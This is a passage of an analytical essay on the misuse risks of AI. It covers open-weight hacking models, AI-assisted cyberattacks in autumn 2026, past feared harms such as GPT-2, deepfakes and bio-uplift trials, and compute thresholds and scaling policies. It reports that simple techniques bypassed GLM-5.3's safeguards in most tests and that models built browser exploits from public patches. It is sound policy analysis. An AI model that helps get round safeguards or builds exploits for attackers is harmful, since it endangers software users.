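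The open models came from Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, published on 16 June, to be about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. The delay could protect people only briefly, since Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

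If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, it published GLM-5.3's weights about 143 days after the Mythos announcement. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. It later assessed that one company had published such a model less than three months after that prediction.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in open models looking dangerous, although CAISI also assessed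 GLM-5.3 in September and ranked it as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills.

Z.ai's own model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports more mixed results. The table shows the card's scores for GLM-5.3, its predecessor and two of the closed models in the card.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym score (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
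| ExploitBench score (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, which is what an attacker needs. It still solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. Both versions use the same base model, so the gain came from further training, and Z.ai says hacking skills grew faster than it expected. The two releases were about ten weeks apart, so a safety check on GLM-5.2 in June would have been out of date by September.

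Barry placed the open model GLM-5.3 6–7 months behind the closed frontier. Measured from October, when Epoch AI published that analysis, the gap puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of March or April, which fits Mythos Preview. Measured from the model's release in August, it points to January or February, before Mythos existed. GLM-5.3 was therefore in roughly the same class as Mythos Preview, but the evidence doesn't show that it was equally good.

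Few people can run GLM-5.3 at home. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte each, many times the memory of a consumer graphics card. Most users have to rent larger machines or pay a company to run the model for them. The model card showed 410,074 downloads in a month, but one organisation can download the files many times, and many downloaders will never use the model for security work.

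### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers were already using open AI tools before GLM-5.3's weights came out. According to Axios, researchers at the company Dream reported in the week of 10 August that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

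In October, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used products, including the programming platform GitLab, that people in the industry began to call it "Black October". A disclosure announces a flaw, usually with a fix, and does not mean anyone has exploited it. Several serious attacks also took place that month. One compromised the European Commission, reportedly with an attack framework called Artex. In another, thieves were suspected of stealing billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That theft is weak evidence about AI, because criminals robbed cryptocurrency companies on a large scale long before these models existed.

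On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it work through a target without constant direction. Artex was the most prominent at the time. Their developers built these programs for authorised security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

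The NCSC said that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the frameworks worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. The agency attributed the lower cost largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models, which may include closed ones.

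Lowering the cost per target can lead to many more break-ins even if attackers get no better at hacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one organisation in 100 has left a well-known weakness exposed. If searching one organisation takes $500 of a skilled person's time, $10,000 covers 20 organisations, with an 82% chance of finding nothing. If an agent can do each search for $5, the same budget covers 2,000 organisations, and the agent should find about 20 with the weakness. In the harm formula, the number of attempts per attacker rises sharply, while the chance of success per attempt stays the same.

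Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the incidents caused downtime and some gave the attackers a foothold inside a network for later use. But the frameworks are noisy on a network, so defenders can easily detect them, and the NCSC thought ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The attacks are easy to detect and therefore easy to count, and some of the rise may reflect defenders learning what to look for. The agency published no figures for before or after September. The frameworks are also hard to withdraw. After GitHub removed one, the number of its installations visible on the internet multiplied. Some of those may belong to researchers and authorised testers, so the growth measures how far the tool spread rather than how many people used it in attacks.

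The NCSC's November statement seems to contradict what officials had implied three weeks earlier. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two statements could both be true if they concern different kinds of attack. A criminal who gets in with a forgotten key or through an unprotected interface exploits none of the newly discovered flaws, so such attacks can surge without a rise in exploitation of those flaws. Alternatively, reports from September and October may have taken weeks to reach the agency.

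### What Epoch AI's test found

The autumn attacks used old weaknesses, but an open model could also exploit newer ones. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Turning that information into an exploit used to take expertise and a lot of time, so few attackers could do it before users received the fix.

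The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user who visited a malicious page could have lost private files without clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and none of the companies that provided the model blocked it.

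The $1,000 figure excludes the more than $100,000 that Epoch AI spent on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment, so a newcomer could not have done the same for $1,000. But that larger sum is mostly a one-time cost, which attackers can share or spread over many targets.

The model failed against Google's Chrome browser at a similar cost of about $100,000. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, previously unknown flaw. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed it on 27 October, so future attacks of this kind should be harder. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

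The researchers tested what one open model could do and did not look for criminals doing the same. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page and make use of the stolen files. But the test suggests that open models can do more than speed up attacks on neglected systems, because users with the latest version of Firefox were also exposed.

### Lambert's argument and his second thoughts

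Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued on 6 October that the danger from Mythos had been exaggerated. He said people who warned of disaster had made a testable prediction. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of capability they feared, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, there would have been more incidents, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

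After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He had said the world would have been "more or less fine", and he now doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly overhaul of how companies maintain software. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder on security and public infrastructure failing, and he saw evidence only of the first.

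The dispute is partly about what the warnings said. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it wrote that if such capabilities spread, the fallout "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. That warning is nearly impossible to refute because it includes no date or measure of severity. Lambert also cites a stronger claim by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". The record so far does not support that claim.

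Lambert's comparison has a weakness that he doesn't address in either quotation. GLM-5.3 came out in late August, after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. If Mythos had been released openly in April, many of those flaws would still have been in place. The calm September is therefore less informative about an open release in April than he supposed, especially if GLM-5.3 was also the weaker model. One month was also a short time to wait for attacks to appear.

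By late November, the evidence supported Lambert's view of the kind of harm but counted against his view of the amount. The NCSC found an acceleration, with attackers exploiting old weaknesses faster and more cheaply. But it dated the rise to September, when Lambert had seen little change. The public record he relied on in early October probably lagged too far behind to show the rise.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* came a week later. It followed a result at AISI, where two models solved the institute's hardest hacking range, a simulated network on which people or models practise attacks. The range's designers had planted no flaw for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

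The December result does not refute Lambert, because he was writing about the harm that follows when a capability spreads. A test range shows what a model can do, but the number of attacks depends on who gets the model. If open models stay four to eight months behind on hacking, one with similar skills should appear between April and August 2027. Its release would test his argument better than GLM-5.3 did, if someone starts counting attacks beforehand.

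### What the dates support

The period from April to August comes close to the paired comparison described at the start. In April capability jumped while a few dozen organisations had access, and officials saw no matching rise in attacks. From 1 July the public could use Fable 5, which shared its underlying model with Mythos 5 but had strong safeguards, and nearly 12 weeks later there was no reported surge. In late August Z.ai published a model of roughly the Mythos class with weak safeguards, and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks to the following month. The sequence resembles that of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

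Access therefore appears to have determined the volume of attacks. The NCSC's description also suggests this, because experts could already exploit these weaknesses with older tools, and other people became able to do so more cheaply and persistently. This counts as an access jump under the definitions used here, even though it depended on better models.

It is much less certain that GLM-5.3 itself caused the rise. Martin's account of the NCSC post mentions cheap open models in general, along with attack frameworks and illegal resellers, and all three may have spread at once. Finding forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces does not require a Mythos-class model. Before the autumn, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the greater danger was a good model that criminals could run in private. In his view, most cybercrime does not depend on one difficult task,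 so an agent that helps a little with many tasks could change it more than one that excels at finding rare flaws.

If Saxe is right, the decisive release may have been GLM-5.2 in June, and attackers took the summer to build it into their methods. GLM-5.3 could also explain the rapid start in September, because people who already had a framework could connect a better model to it without building anything new. Records of real incidents could settle the question if they identified the model used in each attack. If most attackers were using GLM-5.2 or an older model, GLM-5.3 cannot have been necessary.

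Capability limited what these attackers could do. The abilities of the best model available to the attacker mattered more than the number of users in the rare difficult attacks. In the 2025 campaign, one skilled group using a closed model reached about 30 organisations. A state trying to get into one well-defended ministry gains little from a thousand other people having the same tool.

### Did the restricted months buy repairs?

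Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview was that defenders would have a head start. The partners did find a great many flaws, but a flaw that someone has found is still open until its owner fixes it and users install the fix. The benefit of the delay can be put as a product:

attacks forestalled = flaws found early × share repaired in time × share that attackers would have found and used

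If users had installed fixes for 40% of 10,000 flaws by late August, and attackers with GLM-5.3 would otherwise have found and used 5% of those, the delay would have kept attackers from using 200 flaws. The 10,000 figure comes from Anthropic, but the percentages are invented. If users had installed fixes for only 4%, the benefit would fall to 20 flaws. The calculation also includes repairs that software makers would have made by then without Glasswing, so the true benefit would be smaller.

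Repairs probably lagged. In June, Anthropic described checking and fixing as the bottleneck. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warned that organisations had built up decades of postponed maintenance, which skilled people with AI could now exploit at scale. The record pace of patching by September is consistent with defenders having a useful head start, but the 1,000 fixes to the Linux kernel in October came after GLM-5.3's weights were public. By then defenders were competing with attackers, and Epoch AI's test showed that a published fix can help attackers until users install it.

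The most direct check would be to have GLM-5.3 attack the April and August versions of the partners' software. If it could break far fewer of the August versions, that would mean the restricted months made a difference. The same test on similar products from companies outside Glasswing would show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Anthropic and its partners could also publish when they found each serious flaw, when they fixed it, and when most users had installed the fix.

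Incident records would also show what attackers tried. Failed attempts to exploit flaws that Glasswing partners had repaired before late August would be strong evidence that the delay prevented harm. Successful attacks through flaws that already had a fix would mean that the victims had not installed it in time. The lack of a surge in attacks on new flaws, reported in early November, is consistent with a successful head start, but equally consistent with Lambert's view that the danger was smaller than advertised.

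Even a very successful Glasswing would have done little to prevent the attacks the NCSC described. The partners searched their code for flaws, but many of the victims that autumn had left a key or an interface exposed. Organisations have to correct such mistakes in their own systems, and most of them were not partners.

Restricting strong models also hindered defenders. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems, the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offers to scan open-source projects. Lambert argues that open models help to balance attack and defence. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, says defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and he expects attackers to gain more in the short term. Defenders have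 to be more careful because their agents could break working systems, while attackers lose little even if an agent fails a hundred times.

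## Feared waves that did not arrive

Attacks rose after strong hacking models became open, fake nudes spread after open image generators appeared, and spam grew after ChatGPT's launch. But these cases are well known because harm followed. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 risky abilities have become widely available, and that five led to a wave of harm while the other 15 led to no measurable harm. Studying only the five would make any new release look dangerous.

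GPT-2, election deepfakes and AI-assisted biology all prompted serious warnings, and in each case researchers later looked for the harm.

### GPT-2's nine-month release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

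OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse of GPT-2. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and participants showed little understanding of the technology. By November, some people had talked about using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen nobody write code to do so. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. OpenAI was also assessing the risks of a model it wanted to release.

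The delay did little to prevent a flood of machine-written text. Another group had already published a similar model, and no flood followed the full release. Three years later, just before ChatGPT's launch, *Clarkesworld* was still banning only about ten people a month.

GPT-2 was awkward to use and not good enough to mass-produce convincing text. Solaiman and colleagues observed that people still had to supervise it closely to get consistently convincing messages. They warned that a public service for generating text at scale, or an easy interface, could let unskilled people misuse language models, though they couldn't predict when. ChatGPT provided the interface in November 2022, along with a much better model, and floods of generated text began within days. The fear of mass-produced text was correct but early, and someone who declared it refuted in 2020 would have seemed right for more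 than two years.

### Election fakes in 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and many news stories predicted that AI fakes would disrupt that year's elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world.

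In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody meant to deceive. Some candidates used AI to translate speeches, for example, and some chatbots gave wrong answers to sincere questions. Another four cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes. A German Marshall Fund list that began in September 2023 had 133 entries. Both lists miss any fake that nobody noticed, but a large wave should have produced more entries than this. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) also found that deceptive fakes were only a fraction of the political deepfakes online, even during election periods.

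Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. In a count of misinformation about the 2024 US election, "cheap fakes" made without AI, such as slowed-down or selectively cut footage, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes.

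At a few hundred dollars each, one fake is affordable for a campaign, but thousands are expensive. If cost had been holding people back, cheap AI should have led to many more fakes. The Biden robocall suggests that cost was not the obstacle. The man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact, yet nobody repeated the call, which is partly why it stood out. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have discouraged imitators.

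Kapoor and Narayanan think false stories are limited by the difficulty of finding an audience. AI makes these stories cheaper to produce but no easier to put in front of people, and those who seek them out mostly agree with them already. Crude fakes are good enough for that audience, and even realistic ones seldom persuade anyone else. They say this applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties already reach voters equally well, so it may not hold everywhere.

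The undressing cases support their explanation. By 2024 people could use the same kinds of image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate or a fake photograph of a candidate. Capability and access were similar for both uses, but only the fake nudes produced a clear wave of harm. One picture passed around a school is enough to humiliate a girl, while a political fake has to reach and persuade thousands of voters.

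Counting fakes does not measure all of their effects. Daniel Schiff, one of Wack's co-authors, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. That harm could build up without changing the result of any election.

### Two influence campaigns in 2026

AI tools improved greatly in the two years after those elections. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few had previously scored above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

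The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America. Its local staff apparently did not know who employed them and wrote most of its material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge leaked documents and script fake recordings. In one recording, a supposed water-company employee said the Bolivian government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government publicly denied it.

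The incident that reached furthest relied on an older kind of deception. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured a divisive nationalist. A Polish news report about one event then drew a response from a member of the European Parliament.

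The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which received few likes, views or replies, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT for both, but only the articles had an existing audience.

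Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the articles' writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years earlier. Better AI can therefore help a campaign reach an audience, although some placements needed no editor's approval. One fake journalist posted in a section of the US site Daily Kos that is open to anyone.

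OpenAI said that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, but that AI had made some of the work easier. Its ratings reflect how far a claim travelled, not how many people believed it, and two high scores in one report are too few to show a trend. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it remains uncertain whether the campaigns change public opinion. In August, OpenAI had described another elaborate Russian campaign that seemed to reach only small audiences.

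### 153 novices in a laboratory

Fears about biology concern a much rarer and more severe harm. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by Luca Righetti for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work. Righetti and other researchers tested this in the summer of 2025.

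*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Everyone could use the internet, but only 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

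The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

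Less demanding measures favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), so AI most likely gave a modest benefit.

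AI helps novices much more with biology on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). One possible explanation for the difference is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing or watching it. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

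The models' mistakes also mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed participants' conversations from the trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, but that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on would-be attackers being inexperienced. If they are right, the 2025 result may already be too reassuring.

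Better advice may still not lead to more success in the laboratory, since the 2025 models also did far better on tests than their users did on laboratory work. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI evaluated GPT-6.2 on laboratory work only in simulation. The most direct evidence would come from repeating the trial with current models. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, and AI companies launched four new frontier models during it.

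The trial also differed from a real attack in some ways that made success easier and others that made it harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and never had to combine the separate steps into one process. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the steps, but could take longer than eight weeks and might be better at using AI than the participants were. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong.

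### Which obstacles better AI can remove

A quiet period is more reassuring when the thing that prevented harm is something AI can't provide.

| Feared harm | What was missing | Could better AI provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Floods of text from GPT-2 | Reliable writing and an easy interface | Yes, and ChatGPT did |
| Election fakes | An audience open to persuasion | Partly, by helping writers get published |
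| Viruses built by novices | Accurate advice and hands-on skill | Advice yes, skill only partly |
| A real biological attack | Also materials and equipment | Mostly no |

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should strengthen the obstacles attackers face outside AI, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material and tracking access to dangerous substances. These measures work whether or not an attacker used AI, and regardless of which model they used.

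But an obstacle cancels the effect of better AI only if it stops everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 10% chance of getting sound advice, a 1% chance of obtaining the materials and a 5% chance of having the skill. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 20,000. If a better model raises the chance of sound advice to 90%, the chance of all three becomes about 1 in 2,200. Any one attacker is still very likely to fail, but the risk is nine times as high.

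### What a quiet history can rule out

A common objection to this kind of evidence is that rare catastrophes leave no record until they happen, and for biology this is largely correct. Four years have passed since ChatGPT's launch. Even if the risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe had been 53% each year, independently of the other years, the chance of four years without one would have been about 5%. At the usual 95% standard, the absence of a catastrophe so far therefore rules out only an annual risk above 53%, far higher than almost anyone had feared.

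*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. It asked about the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. When respondents imagined a later trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median rose to 0.7%. Four years without such an outbreak would be about 99% likely at the lower risk and 97% likely at the higher one, so we can't tell from such a record which risk is right. Yet if such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the higher risk would mean 400 more expected deaths a year.

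The objection is much weaker for spam and fake election videos, because these harms are frequent. If a release caused even ten extra detectable cases a month, a year without any would be strong evidence against a wave. The election record is therefore useful evidence about the volume of fakes, but weaker evidence about the chance that one well-timed fake decides a close race.

For rare harms, testing the individual steps is more useful than waiting to see whether the harms occur. Hong's trial surprised the forecasters, whose median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the trial was small and the models it tested are now more than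 a year old.

Righetti points out that the trial directly tested only whether AI could help novices do laboratory work they otherwise could not. AI might also help a team of experts design a new weapon, and far fewer people would need access for that to happen. This is harder to test because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

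## Safety gates at the model: thresholds, staged release and withheld weights

A team of experts trying to design a new weapon would need access to only one capable model, so the obvious place to stop them is at the model itself, before outsiders can use it. A law can single out models by the computing power used to train them or by the size of the company that built them. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, offer it to vetted users first, and decide whether to publish its weights.

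### Compute and revenue triggers in law

Training computation is a convenient trigger for legal requirements because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act currently puts a general-purpose model in a "systemic risk" class, normally if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

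| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Further trigger | A decision by the European Commission | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

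Crossing a threshold creates duties but does not by itself stop a release. In Europe, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the provider must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, and protect the model against theft. In the two states, a company that meets both criteria must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The company defines which abilities would be too dangerous, and it does not need official approval to release the model. An early version of New York's law required outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version does not. Both state laws therefore work mainly by giving outsiders information and forbidding developers to mislead them.

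The revenue test exempts small companies from most of these requirements. A developer that exceeds the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must report serious incidents, but its release report need only cover basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A start-up would therefore have lighter duties than a richer company even if its model were more dangerous.

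Both state laws also define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The millions of sexualised pictures made by Grok would not qualify, however large xAI is. Nor would the $893 million in AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025, because they came from thousands of separate frauds.

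The European law is broader because its definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers harm to fundamental rights and effects that come from a model's reach. The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as having systemic risk. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of registered end users. The law presumes a large effect on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This is a rare model-level gate that responds to access, but it fits closed services best because people can download and copy open weights without registering with the developer.

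### Capabilities that slip below the threshold

A compute trigger follows the frontier, but the danger of a particular ability does not depend on how much computation produced it. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Pilz and colleagues found that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of image recognition about every nine months. If the same rate applied here, the time until somebody could reproduce the ability with no more than T operations would be

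9 months × log₂(3 × 10^26 ÷ T)

By that calculation, a developer could build an equally dangerous model without triggering the American threshold after about 14 months, or the European one after about 44 months.

Many of the models behind the harms described so far were far below both thresholds. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the European threshold costs tens of millions. Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, when a dollar bought less computation. All the models Puri considered for fraud, disinformation and sexual extortion fall below the European threshold. DeepNude was a variant of a small image program that ran on ordinary hardware.

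Stricter limits on computing power would not solve the problem. Puri found that campaigns of fake content need less computing power than ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation systems. The computation behind one typical academic experiment could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit strict enough to stop fraudsters would therefore block this ordinary work first. Puri accepts that computing limits can still hold back harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or drone swarms.

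People who adapt existing models also mostly fall outside the triggers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuning a model does not automatically give someone all of a provider's duties. In New York, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not "frontier developers", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That leaves out most people who make LoRAs, most undressing sites and agents such as OpenClaw. A new feature in a popular app need not involve any training either, so X could add its picture-editing feature without coming near a compute trigger.

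California's SB 53 includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. But it also requires a state department to recommend updates each year so that the definition of a covered model keeps applying to models at the frontier. If the threshold rises as a result, the law could stop covering an older model that is just as dangerous as before.

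### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers can test a model's abilities rather than use computation as a proxy for danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, calls for stronger precautions for four kinds of ability. The first is significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make known types of chemical or biological weapons. The second is helping expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. The third is having the opportunity and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth is doing research that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

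Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts review some of the reports. Version 3.0 has no separate threshold for hacking, and Anthropic (2026) lists no such addition in its summary of changes up to May. Anthropic therefore judged the hacking risk without a separate threshold when it decided in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the public.

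The policy also promises less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The 2026 version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be true, but competition can then weaken this gate just when a model is most dangerous. The company says it can still pause if it chooses.

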